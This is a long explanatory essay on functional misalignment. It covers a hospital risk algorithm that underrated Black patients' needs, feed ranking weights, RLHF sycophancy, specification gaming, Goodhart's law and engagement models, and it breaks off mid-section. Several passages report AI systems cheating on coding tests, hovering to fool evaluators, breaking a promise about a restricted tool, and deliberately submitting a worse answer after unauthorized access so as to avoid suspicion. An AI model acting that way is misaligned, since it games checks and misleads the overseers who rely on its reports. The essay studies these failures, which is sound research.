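# When a system optimizes its stated objective correctly and the outcome is still unacceptable

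## How can a system meet its objective and still fail?

Builders train a machine-learning system to predict or maximize some quantity, which is called its objective. A video service might train its system to increase watch time, and a chatbot's developer might train it to give answers that people rate highly. A system can do very well on its objective and still produce results that its users, the wider public or its own builders reject. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls this functional misalignment. Most writing about it concerns social media and, more recently, AI assistants, but one of the best-documented cases comes from American hospitals. Researchers there had access that outsiders rarely get, and could compare a commercial algorithm's inputs and predictions with what then happened to the patients.

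### A hospital algorithm

Large US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) examined one of the most widely used products.

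The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the total cost of their care in the following year, and this prediction serves as a risk score. The claims data include age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were automatically marked for enrolment, and doctors got a prompt to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th. The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015.

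The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of these forecasts would have passed the software. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients, and at any given score they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

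The gap comes from spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations: transport, jobs and child care that get in the way of appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending reproduces the difference, so a Black patient gets a lower score than an equally sick white patient. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

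The best-known estimate of how much this changed who got help comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, and the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That figure is something of an upper limit, because the swap relied on illness counts that could not have been known in advance. In a more practical test, the researchers trained new models in the same way on the same hospital's data and changed only what the models predicted. The table shows what the top 3 per cent of patients under each model accounted for.

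| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, but that group accounted for less of the total spending. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

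Doctors' discretion had done much less to raise the share of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

In this case, the aim, the written objective, the data and the outcome all differed, though people tend to confuse them. The hospital wanted to give scarce help to the patients who would gain most from it, and also to save money. The developers' written objective was to forecast the next year's spending accurately. The data were insurance claims, which record the care people received rather than the care they needed. The outcome was a list that placed healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients. The error came in translating the hospital's aim into the written objective, which used need as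 a proxy for benefit and then cost as a proxy for need. The study examines the second substitution. The first rests on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients gain most from the programme, which could also be wrong.

The same distinction came up in the public argument that followed. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sells the software, to either show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true and the regulators did not dispute it, but they objected to the outcome.

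### Proxies and preferences

In the hospital case, spending is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something hard to measure. The choice was understandable because health has no single measure, sicker people cost more on average, and claims data are plentiful. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, but a better one for this purpose.

Online services mostly rely on engagement, meaning observable use such as clicks, replies, watch time and session length. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those figures represent attention they can sell to advertisers. Engagement is therefore both a proxy for what users want and fairly close to what the company earns money from. A feed that raises watch time but leaves users worse off may still serve the company quite well.

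"What users want" can also mean three different things. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what that person did. A stated preference is what the person says when asked. A reflective preference is what the person wants after thinking about it. Suppose someone most nights watches furniture-repair videos until one in the morning. Her revealed preference is for more repair videos. When a pop-up survey asks what she would like to see, she ticks "news", perhaps because it seems the respectable answer. At the weekend she thinks it over and decides she would like the app to stop at eleven, a wish that neither the viewing log nor the survey records.

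Reflective preference is the most appealing standard of the three and the hardest to define. There is no agreed procedure for finding it, and the same person might reach different conclusions at different times. The hospital software hardly involved preferences, since nobody asked the patients anything. A bad proxy can cause harm even when no person's own preferences conflict with each other.

### How a feed ranks posts

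A recommender is a system that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its own, so the steps are unusually easy to follow. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the version of March 2023. For each request the system gathers roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user follows. After a quick first cut, a neural network estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions on each post: reply, repost, like, click through to the author's profile, watch the video, react negatively. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. In symbols, the score is

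S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is a predicted probability and each w the weight on that action. The published weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

In an invented example, the network predicts that post A has a 2 per cent chance of a reply, 5 per cent of a repost and 40 per cent of a like. Weighting these predictions gives A a score of 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.52. For post B it predicts 5, 2 and 10 per cent, which gives 0.675 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.745, so B ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the one for replies lowered to 5.0. If only that weight changes in the example, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.32, so A ranks higher even though the predictions are the same. Li and Gao likewise treat estimating how users will react as a forecasting task, and setting what each reaction is worth as a judgement that the platform makes. Better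 forecasting therefore cannot resolve a complaint about the weights.

Outsiders can't always see that judgement. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the code the company released in 2025, in which a model predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The code lists 30 ranking weights but sets them all to zero by default, because X supplied the real values from elsewhere. A reader could therefore learn which reactions the system predicts but not which ones it rewards. After adding up the weighted predictions, the system applies further multipliers. Under the defaults, these leave a reply from an account the user doesn't follow with about 56 per cent of its score.

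### How an assistant learns from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training AI assistants, uses people's judgements where a feed uses clicks. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluently. They show people a request together with two of the model's answers, and ask which answer is better. From a large number of such comparisons they fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. The usual rule for fitting it ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

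P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to pick either. If answer A scores one point higher, people should pick it about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the assistant to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Nobody needs to read the answers during this last stage because the reward model scores them.

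As in the hospital example, there is more than one proxy here. The developer wants answers that serve the person well, but raters choose between two texts, often quickly, and the assistant trains on an estimate of those choices. There are also no weights to inspect. If raters liked correct answers and also liked answers that agreed with them, correctness and agreement both raise r, and training pushes the assistant towards both.

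### Who may reject the outcome

Users can look back and reject the outcome because the service gave them what they reacted to rather than what they wanted. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, supports this complaint for political tweets, finding that users did not prefer the ones the algorithm selected for them.

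A minority can have reason to object even when a system serves most people well. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the hospital sample, so any average over all patients mostly reflected other patients' results. It was also hard for Black patients to complain, because patients have little reason to know that a risk score exists.

People without an X account also live with the result of an election that X's feed may have influenced. European law recognizes their interest. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, civic discourse, public health, fundamental rights and minors, and it names the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks.

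The operator may have its own reasons to reject an outcome, and they needn't be moral. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, according to Obermeyer and colleagues. The model trained on total cost picked a group that accounted for 18.7 per cent of avoidable costs, while the one trained on avoidable cost reached 21.5 per cent. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had a reason to change the target. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after users found it too flattering.

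These claims can conflict, and it isn't obvious who should decide between them. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes a group of experts who decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, based partly on how valuable the system's function is to society. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus prefer a rotating panel of stakeholders, because the people an algorithm affects know most about the ethical questions and the history. The two groups could easily disagree about the same system.

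### Lerman's definition

Lerman defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what builders optimize a system to do, which is to predict observable behaviour accurately, and the human goals the predictions are meant to serve, such as people's preferences, values, needs and well-being. "Systematic" means that the errors tend in some direction, so one bad recommendation among many good ones doesn't qualify. "Functional" means that the system performs as designed, unlike in specification gaming, where a system satisfies the literal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

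Functional misalignment differs from prediction error, which better data or a better model would reduce. Lerman argues that such improvements don't eliminate functional misalignment and may even speed it up. The hospital case supports the first claim, since a perfect forecast of spending would still have kept Black patients' scores too low. It doesn't test the second, which needs evidence from systems that influence the behaviour they predict.

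Lerman's definition doesn't fit the hospital exactly, because it was written for digital platforms and medical spending is "behaviour" only in a loose sense, since it combines what patients sought with what doctors ordered. The idea still extends easily enough to any system that predicts its target well, acts on the prediction as designed and does not serve the people concerned. A harder problem is that the definition depends on what people want, need or value. Those can differ within one person and certainly differ between people, so two observers could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given feed is misaligned.

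The name for this kind of failure is recent and not yet settled. Lerman cites earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on the "inversion problem", the difficulty of inferring mental states from behaviour. Obermeyer and colleagues use "label choice bias", which places the problem in the developer's choice of target, and *Acceptable Misalignment* uses "context misalignment". Lerman's term covers both the inference from behaviour and the choice of target, and adds the effects of feedback and scale. This makes it the broadest of these terms and the hardest to test as a single claim.

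## How does this differ from specification gaming?

Specification gaming, a better-known problem, is behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the outcome the designers intended. This definition comes from *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post from the AI company DeepMind by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had gathered about 60 cases by then. In a famous example from Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game, the designers wanted an agent to finish the race as fast as possible, and gave it points for hitting green blocks along the course to help it learn. The agent learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. In another case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

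Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward in these cases rather than the learning algorithm, which found a high-scoring solution as it should. A stronger algorithm may even do worse by the designers' standards, because it can find an exploit that a weaker one would miss.

Gaming remains common in current models. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The test estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek (2026), a technology news site, reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure. If cheating counted as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts the test.

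### Checkable targets and learned ones

A well-made test can show whether a program works, so if a reward for writing code scores broken programs above working ones, its test was badly made. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call this a specification failure. They contrast it with a reward learned from people's comparisons, where there are no known correct answers to check against. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, a reward model that scores agreement highly has fitted its data correctly. The paper describes the resulting bias as a "statistical footprint" of the feedback and proves when it makes the trained assistant more sycophantic.

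The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. Real reward models have limited data and flexibility, so some of the bias measured in practice may be error. Even an accurate record of raters' preferences can poorly reflect what users prefer, because the person comparing two texts usually isn't the one who will act on the advice.

Systems that learn from human feedback can also game their specifications. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human judgements of whether it was grasping an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators sincerely approved of what they mistook for a grasp, and a view from a second camera would have changed their minds. By contrast, a rater who enjoys being agreed with may see everything and still choose the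 flattering answer.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the two kinds of failure apart in a particular case.

Closing a loophole would remove the fault in the boat race. For example, the bonus could depend on the change in the boat's progress along the track, which adds up to zero over a full circle. An engagement feed has no comparable loophole. X can change the weight on replies, but that only replaces one judgement about how much replies should count with another.

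*Would more data or better prediction remove the failure?* This question rules out ordinary prediction error, but it is less useful for ruling out gaming, because the boat's reward contained no prediction to improve. It does rule out the robot hand, since more feedback could teach the reward model to distinguish grasping from hovering. "More data" has to mean more data of the same kind, because a video service that starts asking people whether they were glad they watched has changed what it is trying to predict.

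One difference is whether the fault appears in ordinary cases or only in odd ones. No human racer circles a lagoon to collect blocks, and the designers presumably never considered it. Misleading engagement signals, by contrast, can arise whenever somebody scrolls for longer than they meant to. Flattery also occurs in ordinary conversations. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones on about 30 to 40 per cent of factual questions where the user stated a mistaken belief.

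One test is whether the people who supplied the data would recognize the output as what they chose. The late-night viewer of furniture-repair videos would recognize a feed full of them, even though she wishes the app would stop earlier. The test works here because people can recognize their choices without endorsing the result. Nobody supplied behavioural data for the boat race, so the closest equivalent is to ask the designers, who would not recognize the circling as what they wanted.

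| Test | Boat race | Engagement feed | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a loophole removes the fault | Yes | No | Only where the reward model misread the raters |
| More of the same data removes it | No, the reward was written by hand | No | Only where the reward model misread the raters |
| Where the fault appears | An odd strategy | Everyday use | Everyday use, and more severely under heavy training |
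| Data suppliers recognize the output | Not applicable; the designers would not | Mostly yes | Yes for mild agreement, perhaps not for gushing praise |

The flattering assistant is a mixed case because two faults can occur together. Raters who slightly preferred the warmer of two answers did express a preference for warmth, but they may never have seen answers as flattering as those an assistant gives after heavy training on that preference. The mild flattery reflects what they chose, while the extreme flattery depends on how the reward model extrapolates to answers they never compared.

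### The case against a separate class

A sceptic can accept these tests and still deny that they identify a new kind of failure. AI safety researchers already use the term "outer misalignment" for cases where the objective given to a system differs from what its designers want. An engagement feed seems to be a plain example. It also fits the wording of DeepMind's definition of gaming if the designers intended to serve users but specified clicks as the objective. Krakovna and colleagues also admit that they have no objective way to separate gaming from welcome surprises such as Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against human experts' expectations in Go. If that boundary is a matter of degree, adding another may not help much.

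The other established name is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect more exactly, as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

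The regressional variant needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. In the simplest model,

M = G + noise

where M is the proxy and G the goal. Picking items with a high M picks partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent, average zero and vary by the same amount, an item scoring 4 has an expected true value of only 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In this simple model it produces disappointment rather than harm, since an item with a high score is still better than average.

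In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to conditions where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. The proxy may have been a simplification that worked only in the familiar range, or the world itself may behave differently at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. The boat race is another example, because hitting blocks goes along with racing well until an agent maximizes the block count. The fulsome assistant is probably an example too.

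Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure changes how it relates to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without improving learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the idea to assistants. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The same could happen with agreement, which is a fair sign of accuracy if users are usually right, until training makes the assistant agree whether or not they are. Recommenders that change the tastes they measure may be another example.

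In the adversarial variant, someone else has different goals from the system's designers. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. Similarly, someone on X who knows that the ranking gives replies a large weight can write posts to provoke them. The ranking will then promote those posts because the network predicts, quite accurately, that they will get replies.

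So the sceptic can accommodate most of the cases. The hospital algorithm is harder, because spending understated Black patients' needs before any hospital used it to choose patients, so the failure didn't require the relationship between spending and need to break down. Manheim and Garrabrant do allow for a metric with causes that the goal lacks, such as barriers to care that reduce spending but not illness, and treat it as a worse form of the regressional variant. But it is hard to justify describing a consistent gap between two groups as noise. Raters who like agreement for its own sake present the same difficulty, since they had that preference before anyone trained a model on it.

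### When omissions become costly

The sceptic can also cite a mathematical result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute requires reducing another. The robot raises its objective as far as it can.

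If this process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. While an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can give up a little of it to gain more of an attribute the objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender that affects advertising revenue a, engagement quality q, content diversity d and community well-being w. The true value is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention is represented by a constraint:

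U = a + q + d + w, with a² + q² + d² + w² ≤ 100

The designers put only a and q in the objective because d and w are hard to measure. Suppose the service starts with a and q at 3 and d and w at 6, for a true value of 18, and that nothing can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards a and q, all four can reach 5, which gives the highest possible true value, 20. But the objective can keep rising until a and q are each about 7.1 and d and w are zero, and by then the true value has dropped to 14.1. An operator watching a + q would have seen only improvement, from 6 to 10 to 14.1.

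The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large under two conditions, meaning that for any level of true value, however low, optimization eventually pushes the person to that level or below it. First, among the states that resources allow, those above any given level of value must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. In this example, community well-being would have to be able to get very bad.

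The philosopher Sven Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a two-attribute example that satisfies it, yet maximizing a proxy still raises value from 4 to about 4.25, because the attributes' minimum levels limit the damage. The condition also excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth suggests a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under that condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

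That seems more plausible for a real feed. But neither version specifies when further optimization starts to hurt, so neither can show that a particular service has already passed that point.

The theorem applies equally to boats and feeds, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves call content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of the gap between proxies and values. This supports the sceptic, but the model covers only objectives that leave something out. Neth points out that a proxy can also include all the right things but weigh them wrongly, or track something else that merely correlates with value. A rater's approval, for example, may well depend on accuracy but give it too little weight relative to agreeableness. The model also assumes a single true measure of value, but users, operators and the public may disagree about what that is.

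### Why the diagnosis and remedy differ

The best reason to distinguish the two problems is that they are detected differently. Gaming tends to be visible once somebody looks at what the system did. A short clip of the circling boat is enough to show it, and METR could identify individual attempts as cheating. Somebody who checks a feed's recommendations one by one may find no gaming, because each was a reasonable forecast of what a user would click. Finding the fault takes evidence from outside the objective. For example, Obermeyer's team needed patients' medical records to find it in the hospital software.

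The repairs also differ. Everyone involved agrees that the boat should finish the race, so the remaining work is technical, though it may be hard. Shapira and colleagues propose to reduce sycophancy by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant endorses a user's false belief. Someone has to decide which beliefs are false to apply this penalty, and on contested political or moral questions that decision isn't technical.

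The older concepts of specification gaming and outer misalignment are both defined by what the designers intended. If a company wanted watch time and got it, nothing went wrong by those definitions, but under Lerman's definition the users' complaint can still count.

On balance, the sceptic is right that functional misalignment belongs to the same broad family of mechanisms as Goodhart effects. The new name doesn't help predict when a system will fail, but it is still a useful label for cases where the usual search for an exploit will find nothing and fixing the system requires deciding whose wishes count.

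The word "misspecified" can mislead because it suggests that a correct specification was available. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue that every use of optimization involves value choices about what to maximize, which decisions to treat as open, what to impose as a constraint and how to measure all of this. In one of their examples, a private contractor running city transport might maximize profit while guaranteeing some minimum service to poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency might maximize access to transport within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money, and neither is a mistaken version of the other, but the contractor has no reason to provide more than the minimum.

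Laufer and colleagues also distinguish careless omissions from deliberate ones. A shirt company that minimizes the cost of its textiles may buy from a factory with dangerous working conditions. The formula is identical whether the company overlooked those conditions or chose to ignore them, so outsiders need other evidence to assign blame. They warn against treating "optimal" as a justification in itself. UnitedHealth came close to doing this when it defended its cost forecasts.

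### A model that learns to please its grader

The four tests are based on outputs, so they can't distinguish between motives that would produce the same output. An assistant might agree with users because its training data recorded a real preference for agreement, in which case it represents people's preferences, faults included. Another might exploit the scoring by learning to predict what its grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward, and giving that answer regardless of what the user wants. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, nobody can tell the two assistants apart by their answers.

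Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they changed those beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in code and the users or developers prefer another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a given style:

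grader gap = rate of the style when the grader likes it and the others don't − rate when the others like it and the grader doesn't

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. Two copies are needed, since a single copy might use a style only because the documents had made it familiar. As a check, the team measured a model before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its average gap on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

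The main experiment used several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed much less. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

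The 87 per cent is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it saw any documents. So the striking change was that the model broke its promise less often when it believed honesty would be rewarded. This looks like good behaviour, but it depended on what the model believed about the grader.

Reward-seeking also differs from specification gaming. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can cheat out of narrow habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well while the grader rewards good behaviour. Some cases involve both. The paper cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

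These experiments concern coding style and honesty, and the o3 versions were research snapshots, not OpenAI's released product. The experiments don't show which motive lies behind flattery in ordinary chat. Researchers could use the same method to find out, by teaching one copy of an assistant that graders reward agreement while users want correction, and teaching another copy the reverse. The motive may also vary within a single model. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might follow simple habits about what satisfies users in conversation, yet reason explicitly about graders in the kind of coding task it was trained on.

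## Why can accurate predictions of behaviour misread what a person wants?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform can leave users worse off even if its operators want only to make them happy, because the operators infer what people want from what they do. This argument does not rely on greed, the common explanation for engagement-driven feeds, in which companies take more attention than users want to give because they earn money from it.

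In their opening example, a party guest sits in front of a bowl of crisps and eats nearly all of them before she notices. The host sees the nearly empty bowl, concludes that she loves crisps and refills it. He may be right, but she may also be hoping he'll put the bowl somewhere else. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been a kindness.

### A model of one more item

The model splits a user into two decision-makers. A considered self ("system 2") looks ahead, and an impulsive self ("system 1") reacts to whatever is on the screen. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time, and four numbers determine how the visit goes:

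- v is the average value of an item to the considered self, for as long as that self still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes, such as sleeping or seeing friends.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item sets off the impulse to carry on, so that the user moves to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

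While the considered self wants more, each item brings a net gain of v − W. There is a 1 − q chance that it is done after any given item, so this part of the visit lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user would like to leave, but gets the chance only when an item fails to set off the impulse. The overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W, because the user gives up something worth W and gets nothing for it. Adding the two parts together gives

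expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose W = 1 and v = 1.5. The table shows four feeds that differ only in q and p.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
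| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as the user will stand | 0.8 | 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.867 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The operators can see the items per visit but not the user's utility. As they make the feed more moreish, visits grow from 5 items to 6 and then to 7.5, which looks like steady improvement. If they go any further, the user quits altogether and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when operators can change only the moreishness, the feed with the longest visits leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. This is because visits lengthen as moreishness rises until the user quits, so they are longest at the last point before she does.

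The feed that stays interesting for longer also reaches 7.5 items, but makes the user better off than she was at the start. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a service to randomly chosen groups and compares their behaviour. Such a test would measure the same gain of 2.5 items for both changes.

More detailed statistics on visits don't necessarily help, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. In a richer feed with v = 3, if q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, the average visit lasts 6 items and gives the user a utility of 9. Swapping the two values, so that q is 0.5 and p is 0.8, keeps the average at 6 items but reduces the utility to zero.

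### When engagement is a good guide

Operators choose things they can observe, such as a video's topic, length or format, rather than setting p, q and v directly. Each choice produces some combination of these three hidden numbers, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. Whether longer visits are a good sign depends on where the feed is on this manifold and which way it is moving.

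Moreish content may also be better content. Suppose in the example v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 that p rises. Utility then climbs from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from zero to 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.86 and visits last nearly 11 items. Engagement rises throughout, so session lengths don't show where utility starts to fall.

Engagement also misleads when content takes longer to give people what they came for, as when someone sits through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Even without impulse, a feed with v = 1.2 and q = 0.9 holds the user for 10 items and gives her a utility of 2, which is less than the 2.5 she got from five better items. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best one available, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer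 with less valuable items.

It follows that engagement tracks welfare fairly well if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds a, and v always stays within b of some typical value v₀, then maximizing engagement costs the user at most

2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the length of a visit to the feed that would be best for her. With a and b both at 0.05, v₀ at 1.5 and T at 5, the loss can't exceed about 0.58. Most of that comes from the differences in value, so even small differences matter when visits are long. A library of language lessons might meet these conditions. A feed that mixes gossip, news and friends' holiday photos probably doesn't.

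Operators can learn more by counting people as well as minutes. If users differ in what else they could be doing, a feed that is harder to stop scrolling drives some of them away while holding the rest for longer. Evidence on whether long visits go with frequent ones is mixed. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compared sessions above and below nine thresholds, from 2 to 38 minutes, and found that the longer sessions were followed by faster returns at every threshold. It also found that a lot of shallow browsing was often a misleading sign of whether people would stay with the service. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found instead that people who had very long conversations with Zo, an older chatbot, had fewer of them. Both results are correlations, and keen users may stay longer and come back sooner whatever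 a service shows them.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) explains why it is hard to infer a state of mind, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, from records of behaviour.

They compare this to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return to a submarine. The crew can turn that time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salt affect the speed of sound in water. Interpreting clicks requires a similar theory, from psychology, of how states of mind lead to behaviour. More clicks will improve a forecast of the next click, but they don't supply the theory.

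According to Lerman, the engagement signals that platforms collect also mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially where there are a lot of signals. One likely reason is that people can do quick things more often. Someone can "like" dozens of posts in the time it takes to read one long article, so the log will contain dozens of likes and one article read.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the effect with an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly, while "People You May Know" suggests new friends, whom people choose more carefully. For white users in the United States, Feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and the reverse was true for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. Yet users seemed to value both groups' posts equally when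 the researchers asked which posts they would like to see.

The friend suggestions did not show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task. Both findings suggest that haste is at least part of the explanation, though people may also have given the researchers the answer that sounded fair.

Inversion problems can come from fatigue as well as temptation. Developers usually train software that reads X-rays on radiologists' reports of earlier X-rays, but they want it to match the radiologists' best judgement. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicts their reports accurately will also reproduce the errors they make when tired.

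### Evidence that people want to use less

People who complain about their own scrolling may not mean it, since they can say they want to use their phones less without acting on it. Surveys of stated preferences have the same weakness, including the one in the audit of Twitter's ranking. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for people who would act on their wish to cut down.

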